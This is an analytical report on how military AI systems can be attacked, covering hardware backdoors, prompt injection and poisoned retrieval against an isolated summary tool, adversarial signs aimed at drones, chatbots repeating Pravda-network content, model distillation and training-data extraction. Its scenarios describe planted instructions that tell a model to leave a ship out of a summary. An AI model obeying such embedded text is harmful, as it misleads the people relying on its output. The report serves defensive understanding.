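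China has similar worries about American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

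Hardware tampering is possible in principle. In 2018 Joseph Clements and Yingjie Lao showed that altering the circuits for an average of 0.03 percent of the neurons in one layer could make a small digit-recognition network misread a chosen input. But they knew which network the chip would run. The maker of a general-purpose chip usually doesn't, so a chip that leaks data or shuts down on command is a more plausible threat than one that makes a model misidentify trucks. Chips are hard to check because a thorough inspection usually destroys the chip, so a buyer can only examine a sample.

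### What a signature proves

Smith and Ingram recommend checking downloaded models with cryptographic hashes or digital signatures. If the publisher signs a hash of each file, the buyer can confirm that the files came from that publisher and that nobody has changed them since.

Insisting on a valid signature from the original publisher protects a buyer against tampering by a middleman. The buyer would reject a copy that Choudhary and colleagues had altered, even though no efficient test of the weights could expose the backdoor. But like the hashes on training images, a signature doesn't protect against tampering that happened before signing, whether the cause was a dishonest publisher, an employee or a poisoned data set.

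A component inventory lists the base model, adapters, data sets and software versions in a system. It does not show whether any of them behave well, and it depends on suppliers being honest about what they used. It is most useful after somebody finds a problem. If researchers discover a backdoor in a popular vision model, a defence ministry with good inventories can look up which of its drones use that model, including those whose contractors adapted and renamed it.

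## Can the material a deployed system reads be turned against it?

A language model can go wrong because of a document it reads, even if its weights and software are genuine. Researchers have shown many times that text in an email or web page can redirect a model from its task, and nobody has found a reliable way to prevent this. False articles can also mislead a model without containing any hidden instruction. But nearly all the public evidence comes from commercial systems with an internet connection. The best-known military near miss, in which US forces almost boarded a Chinese ship, looks like an ordinary error rather than an attack.

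### Why a model can treat a document as an order

The developer of a chatbot writes standing instructions, such as "summarise the reports below for a naval analyst". Software joins these to the analyst's question and the reports, and passes everything to the model as one sequence of tokens, $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The model then repeatedly calculates

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

and picks a likely next token. The formula has no separate place for orders and for material to work on. Whether a sentence in a report affects the model as an instruction depends on what the model learned in training about similar text.

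Developers insert markers to show where each part of a model's input begins, and train models to ignore instructions that turn up in documents. These measures make a model less likely to obey such instructions, but don't rule it out. In an example from Mint's *Why AI systems may never be secure*, a user asks for a summary of a thousand-page document in which somebody has planted an instruction to send a copy of the user's hard drive to a stranger, and the model may well follow both requests.

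Attacking a system through the material it reads is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that the developer's mistake is to mix instructions with untrusted content and then trust the response as if a firm boundary separated the two.

### A summary tool on an isolated network

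Suppose an intelligence unit keeps a language model on an air-gapped network. Every morning staff carry in a disk of news articles and other open-source reports. When an analyst asks which ships unloaded at a certain port this week, a search step picks the five passages that best match the question, and the model writes a paragraph from them. An adversary wants to hide the arrival of a ship carrying missiles.

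The adversary could try prompt injection. It might plant a note, invisible to ordinary readers, on a local news site that the unit collects, claiming that reports about this ship are duplicates and that summaries should omit them. The unit would then transfer the page across the air gap as ordinary news. If the attack works, the analyst gets a fluent summary that leaves out the ship.

In poisoned retrieval, the adversary publishes several articles claiming that the ship unloaded grain, and words them so that the search step will prefer them. The articles contain no instructions, and the model accurately summarises their false claims. The adversary could also use plain deception by forging the port's own log, and anyone who read the log would believe it.

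One way to tell which weaknesses are specific to AI is to ask whether a competent analyst, reading the original material without hurrying, would share them. She would not obey a note in a foreign newspaper, and would probably report it, so prompt injection is a weakness of language models. The forged log would fool her too. Poisoned retrieval is a mixed case. Hershkovitz points out that people were manipulating search rankings with link farms and spam long before language models, and an analyst using a search engine might find the same false articles. But she would also see that all five came from sites she had never heard of, which someone who reads only the summary may miss.

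An intelligence service is more vulnerable to this attack than a company, which can restrict an assistant to its own staff's documents. The service collects captured papers and intercepted messages because the adversary wrote them. An adversary who suspects interception can write messages designed to manipulate the service's model.

Isolation does help in some ways. ExecutiveGov describes experiments in which injected text made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and others in which researchers hijacked a smart home system. An isolated model couldn't send data out, but injected text could still make it leave a ship out of a summary. The adversary never sees that summary, so they can't tell whether the attack worked, and failed attempts stay on the unit's disks for an investigator to find.

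### How five articles can outweigh two million

The search step makes poisoned retrieval much easier than the size of the collection suggests. Typical software turns the question $q$ and every stored passage $d$ into lists of numbers, $E(q)$ and $E(d)$, that represent their meaning. It then scores each passage by

$$s(q,d) = E(q) \cdot E(d)$$

and gives the model the few passages with the highest scores. If the collection holds 2 million passages and the adversary planted five, the planted share is 0.00025 percent. But if those five score highest and the software picks five, the model reads nothing else.

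In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues tested whether an attacker could control a model's answers by planting texts in the collection it searches. Each planted text had one part that made the search step select it and another that led the model to the attacker's answer. Repeating the expected question was often enough for the first part. With five planted texts per question in collections of millions of texts, the model gave the attacker's answer about 90 percent of the time.

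In those tests the attacker knew the questions. An adversary can guess that a navy will ask about ships in a port, but would have more trouble guessing the wording, or anticipating a question about something it doesn't know the navy has noticed. Limiting how many passages may come from one publisher would also make the attack harder, though the adversary could get around the limit by setting up more publishers.

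Tools that store their own output have another problem. If the unit saves each summary and the search step can retrieve it later, a false claim can reappear next month as the unit's own work, with no trace of the website it came from. Liu and colleagues warn that long-term memory can make a temporary attack persistent. They also found relatively little research on memory.

### How often injected instructions work

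*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports one of the largest public tests, in which contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, about 3 percent, but in follow-up tests nearly all agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, show a similar effect of persistence. On a set of strong attacks assembled by Gray Swan, a security company, one attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 percent, and a hundred attempts 63 percent. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, the figures would have been

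$$1-(1-0.047)^{10} = 0.38 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-0.047)^{100} = 0.99$$

The real figure for a hundred attempts is far lower, so it is likely that some attacks kept failing almost regardless of how often the attacker tried, while others succeeded quickly.

How often an attack succeeds depends on the task as well as the model. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked about 18 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts worked 79 percent of the time, or 57 percent with extra safeguards. These results are old by the standards of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to the exact rate for a current model.

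Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which makes it look better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues designed attacks tailored to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

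An adversary attacking the isolated summary tool can't adapt in this way, so planting a hundred documents isn't the same as making a hundred attempts and learning from each. But if the tool uses a commercial model, as GenAI.mil does, the adversary can practise on that model for the price of a subscription, though they would still have to guess the unit's standing instructions and filters. Single-attempt rates are probably the better starting point for a planner, with some allowance for practice.

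### Whether anyone can fix it

The NCSC has become more pessimistic about this. It once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Attackers used to carry out SQL injection by typing such commands into web forms, and badly written sites would run them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

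David C's post, which Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* dates to 8 December, argues that the comparison is dangerously reassuring. Current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, so they have no equivalent of the database fix. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports the resulting advice that developers should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority, and limit the harm it can do when tricked.

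That is a judgement about how today's models work, and no theorem rules out a future design that keeps the two apart. But even developers with a commercial interest in denying it largely agree. In the same month, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes a defense that can be built around existing models. One model sees only the user's request and writes the steps as a program. Another model reads the untrusted documents but can't take any action. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks uses that the security rules forbid. The system completed 77 percent of a set of office tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

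This would stop a news article from making the summary tool delete files, but not from distorting the summary, which is supposed to depend on what the documents say. The researchers exclude such cases from their guarantee. A unit could reduce the damage by having the model process each article separately and fill in a fixed form with the ship, the date and the cargo. An instruction in one article then can't remove a ship that another article reports. An article can still put false details in its own form, but that is no worse than poisoned retrieval. Processing articles this way also takes more computing and loses any information the form has no field for.

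### Written signs that redirect robots and drones

Some newer robots and drones use vision-language models, which take in images and text together. A written sign can affect these models even if nobody meant it as input. In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and their model CLIP identified the apple as an iPod with 99.7 percent confidence.

*CHAI* (2025), by Luis Burbano and colleagues, applied the idea to machines that move. The team used software to search for the wording and appearance of signs that would most reliably change a model's decision. A sign on an ordinary car led a drone's tracking system to identify the car as a police car in up to 95.5 percent of trials. Signs caused a driving model to make the wrong decision in up to 81.8 percent of trials, and caused a drone to classify an unsafe roof as a safe landing place in up to 68.1 percent.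 Much of the testing used simulation or recorded imagery, but printed signs also worked most of the time on a small robotic car indoors.

An adversarial patch makes the model misperceive the scene. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from text that the system reads correctly but wrongly treats as a command. Better cameras and text recognition therefore don't protect against a sign carrying such text, and may make the attack more reliable. Plain letters, like a painted backdoor trigger, also hold up better at a distance than many patches.

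The signs still have to be large. Suppose a model needs letters about 10 pixels high. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, the resolution in the decal study, each letter must be 56 centimetres high, and an eight-letter word would be over 3 metres long. A word that long fits on the roof of a truck but not across the roof of a car. Anyone who looks at the image can also read the sign, so the attack is better suited to targeting a drone that acts without waiting for a person. The drone vehicle-finder described at the start only draws boxes and labels. It takes no written instructions, so it can't mistake a sign for one, but a vision-language model that later reviews its images might.

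### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are hard to use and attract few human readers, so the group suggested that the operators were writing for the software that collects text for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming". Automated publishing would also produce a lot of bad pages that nobody reads, so the evidence of intent is suggestive at best.

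In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories in about 34 percent of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to Pravda articles. Follow-up work by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab also found popular chatbots citing the network, according to ExecutiveGov.

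Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August. Four chatbots repeated false claims in 5 percent of 416 answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8 percent. At least some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. NewsGuard asked only about stories it knew the network had pushed, and some of its prompts were leading or asked outright for an article presenting the falsehood as true. Its 34 percent is a reasonable estimate for somebody who already has the false story in mind, but it is too high for chatbot answers in general.

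The researchers also disagree about the cause. According to the grooming account, models absorb the network's claims in training. Alyukov and colleagues instead blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that a chatbot's web search finds mainly Pravda pages. Hershkovitz allows for both routes and notes that the network's material has also entered Wikipedia in several languages, from which it could reach either training data or search results.

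A working link to a recent article is good evidence that the chatbot used search for that answer. A false claim without a link could have come from search or from training data. Repeating the questions with web search switched off, about stories from before the model's training cutoff, would help show which. The poisoning experiments by Graf and colleagues give another reason to doubt that training is the source, since later training on clean data removed most of the opinions they had planted. Retrieval better explains most of what researchers have observed, though training may also have had an effect.

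This is mildly good news for a defence ministry, because it can block a list of websites in an afternoon, while nobody knows how to cleanly remove something a model learned in training. An isolated tool is exposed only if staff bring the articles in. The search feature that the Pentagon advertised for Gemini on GenAI.mil is more exposed, particularly on obscure subjects, which intelligence analysts often ask about.

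### From bad data to a military decision

Armed forces increasingly give such material to decision-support systems, which combine many sources and recommend what to do. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes one that builds a ranked list of targets from intercepted conversations, satellite images and civilians' social media posts. Combining sources protects against an adversary who can corrupt only one of them, but an adversary could stage the conversations, park decoys for the satellite and write the posts. If all three sources agreed, the system would have good reason to rank the false target highly, and so would a human analyst.

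Staff who assembled this picture by hand would have read many of the original reports. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that AI moves staff from assembling the picture to interpreting it. An operator can check a classifier's detection of a tank against the image, but staff often have nothing to compare with a language model's assessment of what the enemy intends, and they tend to trust it when it fits their experience. A deceiver would therefore do best by confirming what the staff already believe, which is also the standard advice for deceiving people.

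The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that the vulnerabilities military AI creates are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but that their consequences are. That fits forged logs and false articles well. It is less convincing for prompt injection. Security engineers have worried for decades about "confused deputies", programs tricked into misusing their authority, but they could usually fix those programs.

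### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive published on 18 September, first reported the case that people now cite most often. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

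An analyst at Special Operations Command produced the report, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The analyst entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which drew on open sources and classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. The incident "almost started a war", one of CNN's sources said. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

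Later articles have made the story sound more like an attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, which is about adversaries corrupting military data, uses the ship incident to illustrate the risks of combining data sources but doesn't mention that the chatbot made a mistake. A reader could easily conclude that somebody planted the false information. CNN's sources describe no deception by China, Iran or anyone else, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up.

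Error is the much better explanation on this evidence, but the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was commercial. Without the manifest and a record of what the chatbot read, outsiders can't rule out that a misleading document contributed. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, one of the sources said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, which makes an innocent cause more likely.

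Bad data can also cause harm without an adversary or a language model. A US missile strike on an Iranian school in late February killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that didn't exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. The people who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error, though critics had first suspected AI.

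The ship incident is still useful for planning against deliberate attacks, because a false claim from one analyst's chatbot led to aircraft being in the air before anyone checked it properly. A planted claim could have had the same effect. It would have been harder to catch if the adversary had also forged the manifest, since officials who checked the manifest would have found that it agreed with the chatbot.

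## What can an adversary learn from a system's outputs and other public traces?

An adversary who can send inputs to a model and read its answers can build an imitation of it and sometimes recover information from its training data. The US government says Chinese companies have copied abilities from American language models on a very large scale. Recovering secrets from training data is harder, though researchers have extracted people's contact details from ChatGPT. An adversary who can't query the model has to rely on traces such as published papers and captured equipment. Some of these help in experiments, but there is no public case of them helping anyone defeat a military model.

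### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction is easiest with a simple model. Take the truck classifier from earlier, with its 10,000 weights, and suppose that it also adds a constant $b$ to its score $s$ before turning the score into a probability $p$. Someone who sees only $p$ can work backwards to the score:

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In an all-black image every pixel is zero, so the score is $b$. If only the first pixel is set to 1, the score is $w_1 + b$, which gives the attacker the first weight. After 10,001 queries the attacker knows every weight and has an exact copy of the model.

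In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea to copy a digit-reading model hosted by Amazon, which took 650 queries and about 70 seconds. Lohn estimates that a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough, which fits small models like that one.

An adversary may recover some of a large network's weights this way, but not all of them. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI language models for under $20 in fees. That layer is a small part of each model and can't run without the rest.

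An attacker who wants a working copy of a large model usually trains a new model to imitate it:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(g_\phi(x_i), f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the target, $g_\phi$ is the copy, and $x_i$ are the attacker's inputs. The attacker trains the copy in the ordinary way, but with the target's answers in place of human labels. The copy has its own parameters and is likely to resemble the target mainly on the kinds of input the attacker submitted.

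### Commercial models and ordinary accounts

AI companies call this kind of imitation distillation, and often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had exchanged over 16 million prompts and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

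DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which makes better training material than the answer alone, and to grade other responses. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The numbers had grown by September. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, according to a story on the website of radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Moonshot had meanwhile obtained realistic prompts for free by secretly passing its own customers' questions to Claude. It showed the customers Claude's replies as its own and trained on the results.

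This exposed Moonshot's customers, because whoever runs a model can see what people ask it. One user, who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Traffic that came through DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database. A military that uses a commercial chatbot through a reseller could leak its own secrets the same way.

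Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. But three US government agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, have made similar ones in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory. They name six Chinese companies, list GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets alongside Claude, and judge that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

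The advisory also calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which is harder to establish. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. Sonnet 4.5 can only have contributed to later versions, so the list doesn't show how much the original R1 depended on American models.

China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. Fortune (2026) describes the February accusations as part of a long-running argument over what counts as fraud and what is standard practice. For a defence planner, that legal question matters less than the fact that the copying apparently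 worked without breaking into the target's network.

### A copy to practise on

An attacker may also want a copy of a model to design other attacks on the original. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues sent 6,400 images to an online digit classifier and trained a stand-in on its answers. They then used the stand-in to design adversarial examples, and the online model misclassified 84 percent of them. The researchers did all the attack calculations on their own computer, where the classifier's operator couldn't see them.

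Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested how well a stand-in model works when the attacker can't query the target at all. They trained a small network on the tiny images in CIFAR-10, and it classified 73 percent of them correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much information the attacker had. An attacker without the target's parameters had to train a stand-in and hope that an attack developed on it would also work on the target.

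| What the attacker knew | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Parameters, architecture and training data | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, and the attacker's own images were blurred | 20% |

Random guessing among ten categories would give 10 percent accuracy, so an attacker who knew neither the training data nor the architecture removed 55 of the 63 points by which the model beat guessing. Knowing the architecture helped about as much as knowing the training data. The two differed by one point, which means little in a single small experiment. The blurring, which imitated an attacker whose sensor differs from the target's, weakened the attack by only 2 points.

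RAND recommends that the Pentagon protect its training data and the details of its models. The experiment supports this rather weakly, because even complete secrecy left the model nearly useless under attack. But secrecy does make an attack more work, because an attacker without the training data has to collect and label their own.

The team also tried two defences, and both had serious drawbacks. The first was to split the training data, build several models, and replace the one in service if somebody stole it. Each model then learned from less data, and with three models, accuracy under attack by someone without inside knowledge fell from 18 percent to between 10 and 12 percent. The second defence scrambled the pixels in a way the attacker couldn't easily copy. It made the attacks much less effective, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 percent when nobody was attacking.

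Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and suggest that the Pentagon repeat the test on its own models. The attacker in this test could edit every pixel and counted any wrong answer as a success. Getting a particular wrong answer is harder. Lohn expected his doctored photograph of Healy Hall to fool many other classifiers, but not to make them all label it "triceratops". Attacks also transfer less well between very different models. For example, camouflage designed for the 2018 detector YOLOv3 lost much of its effect on newer detectors.

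Language models show the same unevenness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to design strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked on up to 88 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 54 percent to GPT-4, but only 2 percent to Claude 2. The researchers suggested that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If that's right, attacks prepared on a distilled copy of a model are more likely to work on the original, which gives a hostile state a second reason to distil the commercial models its enemies use. All these models are now old, and nobody has published an equivalent of RAND's table for current ones.

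### Traces that need no query

An attacker who can't query a military model needs other clues to build a good stand-in. A published paper may reveal a model's architecture or training data. In RAND's experiment, attackers who knew one or the other lowered the target's accuracy by only 2 or 3 points more than attackers who knew neither.

Knowing which open-weight model a system was built on is probably more useful to an attacker. Many builders adapt a public model by retraining only part of it, so an attacker who downloads that model has most of the target's parameters. In 2018 Bolun Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker could use the public original to design images that fooled the adapted version, without the adapted weights. The attack should work less well the more the builder has changed the model.

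Procurement notices and officials' remarks can tell an adversary which company's model to study. Breaking Defense (2026) listed eight companies whose AI the Pentagon had approved for networks that handle secret data. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, telling reporters that Maven had stopped using Anthropic's models months earlier and that its users had tried ChatGPT and Grok. Practising on the public versions of these models would plausibly help an adversary, but no published experiment has gone from such a notice to a successful attack. The military versions may also differ from the public ones, and the Pentagon can change supplier, as it did with Maven.

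Captured equipment could make a white-box attack possible, as in Lohn's example of the crashed spy drone. Armies do take captured drones apart. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that used AI to find targets, and identified the Nvidia computer inside it. Recovering a usable copy of the model is much harder than identifying the computer, especially if the builder encrypted the files.

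Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives one example of what attackers can learn from a stolen product. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. They recovered the product architecture, the parts list and details of an unannounced product. But they got the kit by breaking into networks, and Anthropic doesn't report that they used it to design an attack on the vision system.

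An enemy can also learn something about a model's answers by watching which vehicles a drone follows and which it ignores. The drone vehicle-finder only draws boxes on an analyst's screen, so it reveals much less than a model that steers the drone.

Even visible reactions are a slow way to learn. Suppose a drone follows 70 percent of plain trucks and 50 percent of trucks with a new paint scheme. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with an ordinary statistical test at the 5 percent level, the enemy would need about this many passes over each kind of truck:

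$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.7-0.5)^2} \approx 90$$

Testing a single design therefore takes 180 passes, assuming nothing else affects the drone's course. An enemy might observe that many around a fixed base with daily patrols. Elsewhere, watching is more useful for spotting a large weakness, such as a drone ignoring any vehicle under a tarpaulin.

### How a confidence score can identify a training record

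An adversary might be more interested in the training data than in the model. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the builder trained on it. Because training reduces the error on each example it uses, a model often assigns higher confidence to those examples than to similar ones outside its training set.

Suppose a spy in a shipyard has been sending photographs to a foreign intelligence service, which trains a ship classifier on them. The shipyard's security officers have every photograph that staff took, and they manage to query the classifier. They give it two nearly identical photographs taken a minute apart, and its confidence is 99.8 percent for one and 93 percent for the other. The officers suspect that the spy sent the one that scored 99.8 percent.

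One score is fairly weak evidence, though. Say the classifier is over 99 percent confident about 60 percent of its training photographs and 20 percent of similar photographs from elsewhere. A score that high triples the odds that a photograph was in the training set:

$$\frac{P(\text{in} \mid \text{high})}{P(\text{out} \mid \text{high})} = \frac{0.6}{0.2} \times \frac{P(\text{in})}{P(\text{out})}$$

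If half the photographs leaked, a photograph that looks suspicious has a 75 percent chance of being one of them, up from 50 percent. If one in a hundred leaked, the chance rises from 1 to about 3 percent, so most of the photographs that look suspicious did not leak.

Attackers can do better by training their own models and learning how the scores differ between records the models were trained on and records they weren't. They may then need only one query to the target model to test a record. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues tried this on a model of shopping habits that they had trained on 10,000 records through a Google service. Their attack was typically 94 percent accurate in judging whether a record had been in the training data.

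Lohn explains that models trained on few records are the most exposed, because each record has more influence on the parameters. A narrow military model trained on a few thousand secret images would be a better target than a chatbot. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested membership inference on language models with up to 12 billion parameters, and it mostly did little better than guessing.

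### Reconstructing faces and recovering text

Model inversion produces a picture of what a model has learned about a category. In Lohn's example, an attacker submits a random image to a face-recognition system, makes small changes, and keeps those that raise the system's confidence that the image shows a particular person. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed faces from a system trained on images of 40 people. When shown a reconstruction, the most skilled participants could pick the right person from a set of photographs about 95 percent of the time.

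The number of queries an attacker needs depends on the method and the size of the image. An attacker who tests each of 10,000 pixels separately before every adjustment would need a million queries for 100 adjustments. Attackers who have the model's parameters can calculate the changes directly, without any queries.

An attacker learns more from a category whose pictures are alike. All the pictures in a category for one person show the same face, so the reconstructed image may identify that person. A category for trucks would give a blur that looks a bit like many trucks. A category for one secret type of missile launcher falls somewhere between, and the image might show the launcher's owner how much a foreign service knows about it.

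Language models can also repeat passages of their training text word for word. In a 2021 paper, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Of these, 604 contained text copied from the training data, including one person's name, address and phone number. Unlike membership inference, this attack doesn't require the attacker to have the text beforehand.

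In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got similar results from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to behave as an assistant. They asked it to repeat one word forever, and after a while it sometimes began to output text from its training data instead. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. OpenAI has since blocked this method.

The researchers could confirm that the text was memorised because the same text was on the web. A foreign spy who got a model to print the name of a secret agent would have more trouble telling whether the name was memorised or made up. Getting the same name from several prompts would be some evidence that it was memorised, but a model can also give the same made-up name more than once.

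### Training on classified data

Memorisation has become a practical issue for the Pentagon. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. Until then, language models on classified networks could read secret documents but weren't trained on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would put material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' parameters. Such models might answer more accurately about situations that resemble past ones never made public, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

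The plan includes some precautions. Training would take place in data centres accredited for secret work, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The Pentagon also meant to test the idea first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

These precautions protect the data during training, but the main concern is what users might learn from the finished model. People with the same clearance aren't all entitled to the same secrets. An analyst who studies shipping may have no right to know the name of an agent in a foreign ministry, yet might use a model trained on reports about both shipping and the agent. The analyst could then learn the name without looking for it, and without any outsider breaking in.

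A small chance of a leak adds up when many people use a model. If one question in 100,000 produced a secret that the user wasn't entitled to see, and staff asked 50,000 questions a day, the model would leak a secret every two days on average. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published a real rate for such a model.

The simplest precaution is to give access only to people cleared for everything in the training data, but that would exclude most of the staff the model is meant to help. Another is to keep secrets out of the parameters and let the model look up documents when it needs them. According to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Brian Raymond, whose company Unstructured sells such software, says analysts can then retrieve only what their job allows. Ordinary software can check a person's permission before the model receives a document, but there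 is no comparable way to check permission for a single fact stored in the model's parameters.

Secrets seem safer when a model looks up documents than when it is trained on them, even though Raymond has a commercial interest in saying so. But looking up documents leaves the model open to poisoned retrieval, and it may not give the model the broad familiarity with past operations that the Pentagon hopes to get from training.

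### Limiting what outputs reveal

The most obvious defence against attacks by query is to limit the number of queries. This works best when the defender knows who the users are, as on a classified network. On a commercial service, attackers can open more accounts. The traffic that Anthropic linked to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A daily limit of 100 per account would have required about 30,000 accounts, and Anthropic had already found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000. Such a limit would also drive away heavy users, and Lohn notes that a company paid for each use has little reason to impose one.

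Query limits don't stop an adversary from obtaining conversations that other people have already had with a model. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying conversation logs from legitimate accounts, which gives them a model's outputs without having to query it.

A defender can also make the outputs less informative. In the truck classifier, one pixel with a typical weight of 0.02 changes a confidence near 50 percent by about half a percentage point. If the system rounds its confidence to the nearest 10 percent, the attacker can no longer read off the weights one at a time and needs many more queries. But an analyst may need to know whether the system is 91 or 99 percent sure, and some attacks don't need confidence scores at all. In 2021 Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues inferred membership in the training data from labels alone, by checking how much they could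 alter an input before its label changed. Distillation needs only the text that a chatbot has to show its users.

The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

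Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the builder limits how much any one example can change the parameters and adds random noise to each change. The result must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

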